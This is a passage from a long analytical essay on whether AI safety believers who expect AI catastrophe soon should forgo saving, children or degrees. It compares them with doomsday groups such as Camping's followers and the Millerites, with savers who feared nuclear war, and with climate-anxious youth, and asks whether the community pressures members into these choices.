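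By 2022, the programmer who had saved obsessively to retire early regretted not becoming an expert in AI, although they doubted they would have been good enough to help. They also regretted not trying life without a job before devoting their twenties to making it possible. Their biggest financial mistake was saving too much for a future they didn't want. The couple who put off having a second child in 2020 were already unhappy about it two years later.

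### What ten years of saving would have earned

Soares has not said how much he would have paid into his retirement account, so suppose somebody had saved $10,000 at the end of each year from 2016 to 2025. At a steady return of 7%, the total would be

10,000 × (1.07¹⁰ − 1)/0.07 ≈ $138,000.

Shares did much better than that. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 18% in 2022, but with dividends reinvested it gained more than 20% in five of the ten calendar years. The figures below ignore tax, fees and inflation.

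| What happened to the $10,000 a year | Value at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kept as cash without interest | $100,000 |
| Invested at 7% a year | $138,000 |
| Invested in the S&P 500 | about $209,000 |
| Invested in the S&P 500, with an employer adding 50% | about $313,000 |

A person who didn't save had the $100,000 to spend, so they lost only the $109,000 of growth, plus any employer contributions and the growth on those. If their employer would have added 50%, they lost about $213,000.

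Not saving could have been reasonable in 2016, depending on the person's forecast. Suppose they saw a 50% chance that by the end of 2025 they would be dead or money would be useless. At the 7% return they might have expected, the savings would have been worth $69,000 on average, less than they would have paid in. At the return they would actually have received, that average would have been about $104,000. The decision not to save was therefore defensible on that forecast, though it turned out to be expensive. Few people had a forecast that extreme in 2016, and the same reasoning would not have justified the decision for someone who saw a 10% chance.

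Expecting AI to advance quickly was itself a reason to buy shares. Much of the decade's growth in share prices came from large technology companies, partly because investors were enthusiastic about AI. Somebody who was sure in 2016 that AI would advance quickly, but didn't invest because they thought they would die before they could enjoy any savings, was right about the technology but missed the profits. One LessWrong user who thought in 2022 that they might be dead within ten years was buying shares in AI companies anyway.

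The things the money bought instead are harder to value. People with short timelines have mentioned a trip to Thailand, parties and a more comfortable life, but nobody has published a ten-year record of their spending. Someone who spent $10,000 a year on things they barely remember made a bad trade, but a researcher who used the money to live on a lower salary might feel differently. Some of those researchers would surely pay $209,000 today to have had those ten years of work.

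### Taylor's "scam"

In 2019, two years after her breakdown, Taylor published an essay on LessWrong that called short AI timelines a scam. Most of it is about incentives. Companies attract money and attention by promising that AI will come soon, and think tanks become more important if governments need advice about a dangerous new technology. Taylor noticed that when Marcus criticised deep learning in public, other researchers often objected to his manner or his claims to have had the ideas first, while agreeing that the method had limits. She also worried about people who said their reasons for expecting AI soon were too dangerous to publish, because outsiders could not check those reasons.

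Taylor argued that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its organiser knows what he is doing, and she didn't claim that everyone involved was lying. One critic replied that it was unfair to call honest but biased people scammers, and that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. This objection was strong in 2019. As another commenter pointed out, most AI researchers then considered long timelines the respectable view, and Hinton and other leading figures had said human-level AI was far away. Many researchers also feared that exaggerated promises would disappoint people and cost the field its funding.

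The best suggestion in the discussion would partly solve the problem of secrecy. Someone who can't reveal a technical argument can still publish their whole probability distribution and say how much of it depends on that argument and how much on public evidence. A reader planning a career could then ignore the secret part. Few forecasters did this, and Taylor was right to complain that people were asking for a lot of trust.

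However, people can have selfish reasons for making a prediction that turns out to be true, and Taylor was wrong about where AI was heading. She wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had believed the technical case for short timelines. Six years later, a commenter who had shared some of her doubts came back to say that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters had been right that people underrated it. The case for short timelines has grown stronger since then, and by late 2026 AI was speeding up its own development.

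### An alarm that always seems to rise

Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028*, from June 2025, compared talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine accepted that AI was advancing and that the danger was real, but thought the community had exhausted people, and made some of them unkind or dishonest, by trying for about twenty years to frighten them into action. Valentine suspected that many in the community were expressing much older pain, perhaps from infancy, and that frightening one another made them feel heard without comforting them.

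Valentine proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in 2025, with disaster always just ahead, the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom. The proposal resembles a stop-loss order in finance, which is an instruction to sell automatically if a price falls to a set level.

Habryka objected to the date because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful start to 2028 wouldn't contradict them. Another commenter thought Valentine's plan was backwards, and that people should relax more now and work harder as the end approached. Valentine accepted that the date was a poor choice, and had assumed from what people talked about that most of them expected AGI within a few years. Habryka agreed that the shortest forecasts got most of the publicity and expected this to cause trouble later.

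Two people's alarm also eased at times rather than steadily rising. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly believed the dates in *AI 2027*, that his timelines had since lengthened by about a year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". Another commenter first estimated in the mid-2000s that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 they had moved away from that forecast because nothing like ChatGPT existed. GPT-3 made them nervous again, and its successors brought them back to about 2035.

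The second commenter also said that AI was probably one insight away from closing half the remaining distance to AGI, but wouldn't say what the insight was. Valentine had been hearing such claims since joining the community, and ignored any that came without reasons. Somebody replied that a person who guessed two insights in 2010 and one in 2025 could have been right both times. That is true, but a stranger's claim about an insight they won't disclose is not a good reason to leave a degree.

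Valentine wanted a way to tell whether people were responding to the evidence or to their own distress. One commenter suggested looking at which subjects they dwell on. The commenter argued that timelines are more exciting than useful, while the opposite is true of research into how AI models work, and guessed that by this standard most people involved were driven by emotion. The test can be applied without waiting until 2028, but it is unfair to people who have a practical reason to keep asking about dates, such as a 22-year-old choosing between a job and a doctorate.

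### How much should past failures count?

A failed prediction counts most heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain. Yudkowsky chose the range 2005–2020 so that a date outside it would be unlikely, and its failure is therefore good evidence that he was overconfident in 2001. If someone gives an event a 27% chance of happening by 2028, as Kokotajlo once did, and it doesn't happen, that is much weaker evidence against them. Suppose a reader equally trusts this forecaster and a sceptic who gives the event a 2% chance. If the event doesn't happen by then, the reader's trust in the sceptic should rise from 50% to only about 57%, because 0.98/(0.98 + 0.73) ≈ 0.57.

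By that reasoning, January 2028 is now a better test than when Valentine proposed it. A forecaster might give a 50% chance, the middle of the AI Futures Project's latest range, that AI will beat top experts by then. If it doesn't, the same calculation would raise the reader's trust in the sceptic to about 66%, and people who have made sacrifices because of the latest forecasts should be willing to reconsider those sacrifices.

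Past failed predictions are a much weaker reason to expect another failure when the evidence has changed. In 2001 Yudkowsky relied on a design for a machine that nobody had built, while forecasters in 2026 can measure systems that already do difficult research. One participant in the 2025 discussion put an 80% chance on current methods leading to superintelligence, and planned to lower it to 70% if AI hadn't produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. The revision is small, but the participant announced it in advance and tied it to something other people can check. The commenter who moved their forecast back to 2035 expected language models to stall before 2028, but so far progress has sped up.

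Short-term swings in opinion are still a poor guide. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how the predicted arrival of AGI moved earlier in late 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, while AI steadily became more useful.

We can also learn much less from AI's progress about whether it will kill people than about when it will become powerful. Some of the early arguments for doom relied on a sudden leap by a small team with little computing power, and AI has not developed like that. But a reader of Valentine's post pointed out that the obvious way to learn that superintelligence is safe is to build one and survive, and that test could itself be fatal.

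## How have other groups behaved when they expected the end of the world?

People who expect a disaster soon have often based financial decisions on that belief. In a 2011 experiment, nearly all the followers of a preacher who had predicted a date for the Rapture preferred $5 immediately to $500 after that date. Americans who feared nuclear war seem to have saved less than others. We know less about what believers do when the disaster doesn't come, because the most famous study of this is unreliable.

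None of these groups closely resembles the AI safety community. The table shows when each group expected the disaster, why, and whether its members thought anyone could prevent it.

| Group | Expected date | Grounds for the belief | Could people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1840s | A one-year range, then October 22, 1844 | Calculations from the Bible | No |
| Dorothy Martin's UFO group | December 21, 1954 | Messages Martin said came from aliens | No, though they later said they had |
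| Harold Camping's followers | May 21, 2011 | Calculations from the Bible | No |
| Americans who feared nuclear war, 1980s | None | Weapons and hostile governments | Yes, through governments |
| People worried about climate change | Gradual harm | Scientific evidence | In part |
| AI safety community | A range of dates | Arguments and evidence about AI | Most think so |

### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

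Harold Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and, from a verse comparing a thousand years to a day, concluded that the end would come 7,000 years later. He predicted that God would take the saved to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world. If he was right, money would be useless to both groups after May 21.

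*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) used this prediction to test whether Camping's followers believed what they professed. In the two weeks before the date, the economists recruited followers at a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California. For comparison, they also recruited people at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists expect Christ to return soon but don't believe anyone can know the date. The final sample was 23 Family Radio followers and 29 Adventists.

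Each person looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The economists tossed coins to decide whether the person's choices would count. If they did, the economists drew a ball from a bag. A person who had circled the amount on that ball got a post-dated cheque for it, and anyone else got a cheque for $5 that day.

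Under these rules, it pays to answer honestly. For example, someone who would wait for $20 but circles only amounts above $100 may miss out on $50. People also chose privately, so they couldn't use their answers to impress other believers.

The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 would not wait even for $500, and the other wanted $200. If a follower was otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, and p was the chance they gave to the world carrying on, they would be indifferent between $5 now and $500 later when

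5 = (5/7) × p × 500,

which gives p = 1.4%. Followers who refused $500 must therefore have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Most of them also said in a questionnaire that they were certain.

The economists tested whether belief weakened when it cost more. Some people had a 50% chance that their choice would count, and others only 6%. The difference in odds had no visible effect, but with so few people, only a large effect would have shown up. About half of those who read the consent form declined to take part, some because it seemed like gambling or like working on the Sabbath, so the sample probably lacked the strictest believers.

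The experiment is good evidence that people can sincerely believe the end is imminent, even when outsiders suspect they are only saying so. But their sincerity doesn't show whether the belief is true or whether their group pressured them to act on it, since a person can sincerely believe something because everyone around them punishes doubt.

The same test would reveal almost nothing about someone with Soares's forecast. A 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years implies only about a 0.5% chance in the next four weeks, so, impatience aside, they should accept $5.03 in four weeks in place of $5 now. They should ask for $10 only if the wait is ten years. Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017, when the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. That is like borrowing at about 5.5% a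 year above inflation. Many people who fully expect to see 2030 would accept that rate, so the bet is much weaker evidence of belief than refusing $500.

Several of Camping's followers told the economists they were making material decisions because of the prophecy, and newspapers described believers who spent down their bank accounts or closed their businesses. This made sense because they were almost certain the prophecy was true. The same reasoning doesn't justify such behaviour for someone who considers a wide range of dates possible and sees a fair chance that no catastrophe will happen.

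### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, because it had no fixed date and was based on evidence that anyone could examine. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. In 1983, about half the country gave a world war roughly the odds that Soares now gives an AI catastrophe, although many people presumably expected to survive the war.

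The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war had reduced saving across the American economy, as the savings model used earlier for retirement would predict. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added a measure of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for predicting the national saving rate after the Second World War. One version used the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks humanity is to destroying itself.

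An earlier version of the study, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), found a large and statistically significant effect in every test, but Slemrod did not consider the results conclusive. His caution was sensible because the clock had moved only a handful of times, and the saving rate also responds to inflation, taxes, share prices and the age of the population. If any of these changed when the clock did, its effect on saving could easily look like an effect of fear.

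Slemrod then compared twenty rich countries from 1981 to 1984 in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, using Gallup surveys of how likely people thought a world war was. Adjusted for other influences on saving, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percent higher.

This effect is implausibly large if fear was the only cause. Suppose 10 people in every 100 start to think a world war is likely and nobody else changes their behaviour. To lower the national saving rate by 4.1 points, each of those 10 would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, and few people save that much to begin with. Perhaps other people also became more afraid, but not enough to think war likely. Or perhaps the more fearful countries differed in ways the study didn't measure, such as how generous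 their state pensions were.

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod found in telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990 that people who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

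This is the best evidence that fear of a global catastrophe can reduce saving among people who belong to no particular movement, but it doesn't prove that the fear came first. A person who has just lost a job may both save less and take a darker view of the world, and researchers can adjust only for what the survey measured. The American personal saving rate also fell sharply during the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, when it should have risen if fear had been a major influence. Rising share prices may have hidden the effect by making people feel richer, but fear was evidently not the main influence on saving.

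The comparison with AI is weakest on prevention, because most of the people in these surveys had no part in arms control and only had to decide what to do with their money. An AI safety researcher may also save less because they chose a lower-paid job to work on the problem. In a survey that recorded only their fear and savings, this would look like fatalism.

### Climate change and the wish for children

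Worry about climate change, like worry about AI, rests on argument and evidence, and in both cases people think they can reduce the danger. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman, Marks et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 39% were hesitant to have children because of climate change.

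*Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making* (Dillarstone, Brown and Flores, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In 12 of them, people more concerned about the climate tended to want fewer children or none. Some feared for the child's future, which is also a common worry about AI. Others thought another person would add to the damage to the climate. This second reason has no real equivalent for AI, since people don't think that having a child makes superintelligence more dangerous.

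Being hesitant at 20 about having children is a poor guide to whether someone will have them by 40. Many people who are unsure will have children anyway, and some who feel sure they want them won't find a partner. In the ten-country survey, 39% of people were hesitant. If one in ten of them eventually went without children because of the climate, that would be about 4% of everyone surveyed.

Studies of actual births are much rarer. In *Are Environmental Concerns Deterring People from Having Children?* (2022), the economists Lockwood, Powdthavee and Oswald followed thousands of British adults who had no children at the start. Those with the greenest habits were less likely to go on to have a child, after adjusting for age, education, marital status and several other differences. This is better evidence than stated intentions. But the study measured people's habits rather than their fear, and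 people who organise their lives around a cause may want children less for other reasons.

The evidence about AI is even weaker, since the LessWrong surveys covered only plans for children. Following up with the same respondents ten years later would be far more informative than repeating the question. Climate change harms people gradually, so couples can often wait a few years without expecting the world to be unrecognisable, but somebody who expects superintelligence by 2032 may feel they have no time to wait.

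### When the date passed

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that year ended, many of his tens of thousands of followers settled on October 22, 1844 as the new date. Some left their crops in the fields. A historian quoted by Augenblick and colleagues describes the Millerites as "quite sober and unmarked by fanaticism", though they reportedly made very costly financial decisions as the dates approached.

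The Millerite movement split after its predictions failed. One branch became the Seventh-day Adventists, who stopped setting dates but still think the end is near. Leaders of another branch, who later formed the Jehovah's Witnesses, predicted 1874, then 1878, then 1881. The comparison group in the Camping experiment were Seventh-day Adventists, so their church had already learned from a failure much like the one Camping's followers were about to experience.

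Camping's followers changed the date within hours. The economists collected 1,538 messages posted to an online forum devoted to the prophecy in the month before May 21 and the month after. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. The revisions continued until about May 23, when Camping announced that an invisible "spiritual judgment" had taken place. Those who had stopped believing probably stopped posting, so the forum may make the group look more stubborn than it was.

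AI forecasters also revise their dates. The AI Futures Project moved its estimates later in January 2026 and earlier in April, before any of the dates had passed, and published its reasons. Camping's followers made changes only when the passage of time forced them to, and each time they made the smallest change that would preserve the prophecy. Critics sometimes equate the two kinds of revision, which would be fair if a forecaster behaved as Camping's followers did.

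### What happened in Dorothy Martin's house

The usual source on failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined the group. According to the book, the believers had made little effort to win converts beforehand. When no saucer came, they announced that God had called off the flood because their group had spread so much light, and they began seeking publicity. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with what you have seen. Winning converts would ease that discomfort by making the belief seem more credible.

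Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the original study's central claims are false. Martin and her chief supporters, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, had been looking for converts for months. They sent out her messages, planned a book, and told visiting teenagers that they were among the few who would be saved. The psychologists' own notes record much of this.

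The researchers also interfered. The group believed Riecken had special spiritual importance and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. When Laughead followed, Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and left himself no way back, and said "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

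Laughead's speech is the clearest example in these cases of how sacrifices can trap someone in a belief, which critics fear also happens in AI safety. But the speech was one man's answer to a researcher who was pretending to need reassurance, so we can't tell from it how common the reaction is.

Kelly also shows that the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She spent decades teaching new followers about aliens, but she never defended the flood prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

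The archive seriously undermines the book, but Kelly overstates the evidence when he writes that belief died. He found no record that the Laugheads recanted. According to Festinger and his colleagues, they were waiting in May 1955 for another saucer, which a different medium had predicted. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' wider commitment to UFOs deepened. Kelly replies that Festinger's theory was about the specific prophecy. That is a fair criticism of Festinger, but the wider commitment matters more to the question of whether believers return to ordinary life. An AI researcher could similarly stop expecting the end in 2027 and still live as if it were near.

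The scandal does not refute the theory of cognitive dissonance either. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a colleague point out that thousands of later experiments have tested the theory. They add that the original book set five conditions for belief to intensify and did not claim that the effect would last.

Rationalists had relied on the book too. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that Yudkowsky had used it as a source for an essay on "evaporative cooling", the idea that a group can become more extreme after a setback because its moderates leave. This idea doesn't depend on the example of Martin's group. Suppose two members of a group are 95% sure of a prophecy and eight are 60% sure, for an average of 67%. After it fails, everyone becomes 10 points less confident and six of the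 moderates leave. The remaining four are 67.5% sure on average, although each of them is less confident than before. An outsider who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the failure had strengthened their faith.

### Do groups survive?

Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) that collapse is the most common outcome for groups whose prophecies fail. Scholars of religion have often said that such groups usually survive, but Kelly argues that researchers miss the collapses because surviving groups are easier to find and study. The Millerites, for example, are famous partly because their successors now number in the millions.

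Groups can also survive in a weakened state. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes how members of a small Baha'i sect went into fallout shelters in April 1980 to await a nuclear war that they expected to kill a third of humanity in the first hour. An earlier study of the sect found that the failed prophecy reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that they made less effort to win converts after prophecies failed, the opposite of what Festinger's account would suggest.

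Kelly also finds that groups do better after a failed prophecy if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on one person's revelations. By that standard, the AI safety community would probably survive an uneventful 2028 easily, since its arguments draw on published research and many of its members never accepted an early date. Its survival would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of its forecasts.

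A group that believes it can prevent a disaster can take credit when the disaster doesn't come. Martin's followers could say that their goodness had stopped the flood, although Camping's could not claim to have stopped the Rapture. If no AI catastrophe comes, people in AI safety may also want to take credit. They might be right, because laws, safety research and an agreement between governments can affect what companies build. To make the claim credible, they would have to say in advance which measures they expect to work, and then show that those measures changed what the companies did.

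## Does the community demand these choices of its members?

The AI safety community as a whole doesn't seem to demand that its members stop saving, stay childless or leave university. But some student groups have rewarded newcomers for adopting the belief that leads to such choices, and a few small groups on the community's edges have taken over most of their members' lives.

### Telling a demand from a belief

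Two researchers might both stop paying into their pensions, one after deciding alone and never mentioning it at work, the other because colleagues treated saving as a sign of not understanding AI. Only the second gave in to group pressure, but their bank statements would look the same.

The signs of a demand are instructions to members to give something up, penalties for refusing, and obstacles to leaving, such as depending on the same people for a job and a home. Penalties matter most, because an expectation without them is only advice. A group can also pressure people into a belief that then leads them to make sacrifices, so it matters how newcomers come to believe it.

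Many people who call the community a cult don't look at how it treats its members. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that it had "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs", according to Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compares Coxon's warning with failed predictions of famine and the end of oil.

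Spencer Greenberg guessed on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. His list begins with strong non-mainstream beliefs and a charismatic leader. The rationalist community has the unusual beliefs, and many would say it has the leader, but a small political party could have both without demanding sacrifices from its members.

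### What leaders and employers ask for

Prominent members mostly advise against drastic choices. Mowshowitz tells readers to live a mostly normal life, Kaufman defends retirement accounts, and Salamon opposes setting aside family plans. Brennan writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article for Asterisk, that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from efforts to build the community, discourages social isolation, and rarely directs his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Brennan had unusual access as a rationalist who knows many of the people involved, but may for the same reason have been kinder to the community than an outsider would be.

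There is some evidence of pressure not to have children. A participant in the debate between Salamon and Habryka thought such pressure was harmful, and Wise warned against treating childlessness as a sign of dedication. Both were probably responding to things people had done. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor describes pressure at MIRI over what she said about AI, not over her savings or family.

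Everyone at a workplace can share a habit without being pressured into it. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz says that the RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. They could all have reached that conclusion from studying the same weapons. The same may be true of the London researcher's workplace, where by his account nobody took more than the minimum pension. Evidence of pressure would have to include a report from someone who saved more there and was treated worse for it.

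### How newcomers come to believe

The most detailed account of pressure on recruits is *University EA groups need fixing*, by a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. Three months after getting involved as a first-year student, he went to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat that seemed exclusive. Almost everyone at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He had no time to check their arguments, went home convinced, and took several months to "sober up". People in the movement had rewarded him socially for adopting the view, and they expected him to justify himself when he dropped it.

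By then he had treated other students similarly. At the end of an introductory course, he asked the participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, although neither had any background in AI. One said climate change and two said global health. He urged the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the others.

The movement also paid him what he calls an outrageous amount to run a student club. But he doesn't describe anyone asking students to drop out or spend their savings. He suspects he overestimates how much organisers influence people, since those who stay tend to have already held similar views. When he left, he planned to keep spending time with the other organisers, which would be hard in a group that punished people for leaving.

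Someone who replied had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. They explained that a person who thinks the end of the world is imminent will see anyone who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful". They also said that the field's core researchers are often much less certain than its general mood suggests. A first-year student at a retreat is likely to pick up that mood without learning how uncertain the researchers are.

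Researchers may feel a different pressure later, when the field is the only one they know. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, young people can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving the field's "ideological island". A researcher who stopped believing in short timelines might struggle to find anyone who valued their work. Specialists in many small fields have this problem, though. AI safety researchers also avoid journals partly because they think journals are too slow.

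People outside the community also fear an AI catastrophe, which suggests that social pressure is not the main source of the belief. A 2022 survey that Nolan cites found that the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Some staff at AI companies are afraid too. Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

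The survey is the better evidence, because Anthropic has many ties to effective altruism and Goertzel says Coxon belonged to the movement. It shows that people can come to take the danger seriously without joining the community. It doesn't explain why some people in the community put the risk at 50% or more. Social pressure could account for part of that difference.

Other critics blame the AI companies. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, finds Coxon's claim preposterous and suggests that working at these companies distorted his judgement. If they are right, the pressure on a frightened engineer may come from an employer rather than a forum.

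### Groups that were hard to leave

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the rationalist community's history that held very strange beliefs, and interviewed ten people with ties to such groups. At Leverage Research, staff lived together and mostly dated and socialised with one another. The organisation provided meals and transport and handled their mail. Some felt helpless in the wider world after they left. At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader dealt with objections by asking several followers what they thought. If three said he was wrong and one said he was right, he sent that one to talk to the objector. According to Brennan, the violent splinter group that turned against CFAR has no former members.

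These were high-demand groups, but AI forecasts were only part of the cause. Leverage's research centred on a theory of psychology, and Black Lotus borrowed ideas from a role-playing game. Brennan thinks the enormous stakes of AI still made people easier to exploit. Someone who expects extinction but lacks the skills to work on AI safety may join any project that seems useful. They may also spend hours in tense conversations about the depression or procrastination that keeps them from contributing.

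The same sense of mission helped some people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the rationalist community. At Benton House, its first group house, he got out of bed because he felt the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned to, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity. Brennan found that groups did better when they had practical goals they could visibly succeed or fail at, and worse when members mainly analysed one another.

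Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation can have very different experiences. A major reason is that some feel secure enough to push back or leave and others don't. Savings and qualifications provide that security, so someone who gives them up, even if nobody asked them to, may later accept demands they would have refused at the start.

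Most people in AI safety don't make these choices. One former MIRI employee began dating someone from OpenAI while working at MIRI. The employee felt no pressure to end the relationship, and MIRI welcomed the partner at its events. Valentine left CFAR in 2018 and has since criticised the community at length on its own forum. About ten people in the forum discussions said they still saved or invested, and the response to them suggests that the community doesn't demand poverty.

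### Cultists or hypocrites?

Critics also make opposite complaints about how believers live. Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, reported on researchers who had stopped saving, under the label "AI Death Cult". The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the danger is imaginary, complains that believers change too little. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he writes that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so.

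Critics can't fairly accuse the same person of both belonging to a cult and being insincere over the same choice. Someone who stops saving for retirement may have joined a cult, but evidently means what they say, while someone who keeps saving may be insincere, but hasn't given up their pension for anyone. If stopping is evidence that a person belongs to a cult, continuing to save must be evidence that they don't, so a critic who would condemn them either way isn't using their behaviour as evidence.

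The two complaints could still be true of different people. One person could also attract both, for example by leaving a degree for the cause while paying into a pension. A critic might also think the belief is too extreme for anyone to live by sensibly, but that is an objection to the belief itself.

Oddly, the plainest calls for drastic financial decisions come from sceptics. The economist Tyler Cowen wants worried people to buy puts, contracts that pay out if share prices fall below a set level. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a large fall. He expects many AI disasters to frighten investors well before everyone dies, which would leave time to collect the money. He suspects that people who won't buy puts know, deep down, that AI won't be so bad.

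Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people worried about AI safety start from the expectation that AI will become extremely powerful, which is a reason to buy shares. Some of them had told Yglesias to buy Nvidia, which paid off well, and others advise betting on a rapid rise in the whole market. For an investor, the opposing view is that AI is a bubble.

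Suppose puts are fairly priced if there is a 5% chance of a crash in the coming year. A worried person who expects an AI boom might see a 3% chance of an ordinary crash and a 1% chance of an AI disaster that investors notice in time. The total is only 4%, so the puts are too expensive for that person. Adding a 6% chance of a disaster that kills everyone without warning doesn't change this, because nobody could collect. Someone who sees a higher chance of a disaster that investors notice in time should consider Cowen's advice, but refusing to buy puts is weak evidence of insincerity.

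Greg Colburn showed conviction by accepting a bet with Bryan Caplan about the end of the world, but someone who turns down the same bet may just be making a sound financial decision. In 2026 Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030. The terms are the same as in Caplan's (2017) bet with Yudkowsky, but Colburn has less than four years to repay, so he is in effect borrowing at more than 19% a year above inflation. Many people could get a cheaper loan from a bank, which also couldn't collect if the world ended.

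Heavy borrowing is no better a test. A person who borrowed $100,000 at 5% interest would owe about $163,000 after ten years. On Soares's forecast, there is an even chance that they would have to repay it.

### Why behaviour is a poor measure of belief

A LessWrong post about betting on doom gives several reasons why sincere believers may live much like everyone else. They can be right about the disaster but wrong about the date, and lose their money before it happens. Different disasters also call for opposite preparations, so someone who fears several may have no obvious plan. Even people who know they are dying change their spending little, apart from medical costs, so an ordinary budget doesn't prove that a person expects a long life.

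The post's main explanation is social. People have a ready-made plan for a normal future, but they would have to invent one for a strange future and defend it to their families. Campaigners also need sceptics to take them seriously, and a funder may stop listening to someone who has emptied their pension to pay for a bunker.

How much we can infer about someone's sincerity from their behaviour depends on how extreme their forecast is. Suppose we think a person is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 95% of insincere people keep saving. If the person claims to see a 20% chance of doom, perhaps 90% of sincere people would keep saving too, so seeing them save should lower our confidence in their sincerity only from 50% to 49%. But if the person claims to be almost certain of doom within ten years, perhaps only 30% of sincere people would keep saving, so seeing them save should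 lower our confidence to 24%.

The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who told an audience there was a 99% chance that AI would wipe out humanity in about ten years. The professor avoided Bloom's questions about retirement and his children's education, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views did not affect how he lived. That suspicion was reasonable about someone so certain, but it would be unfair to most people in AI safety.

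### Does the fear drive young people away?

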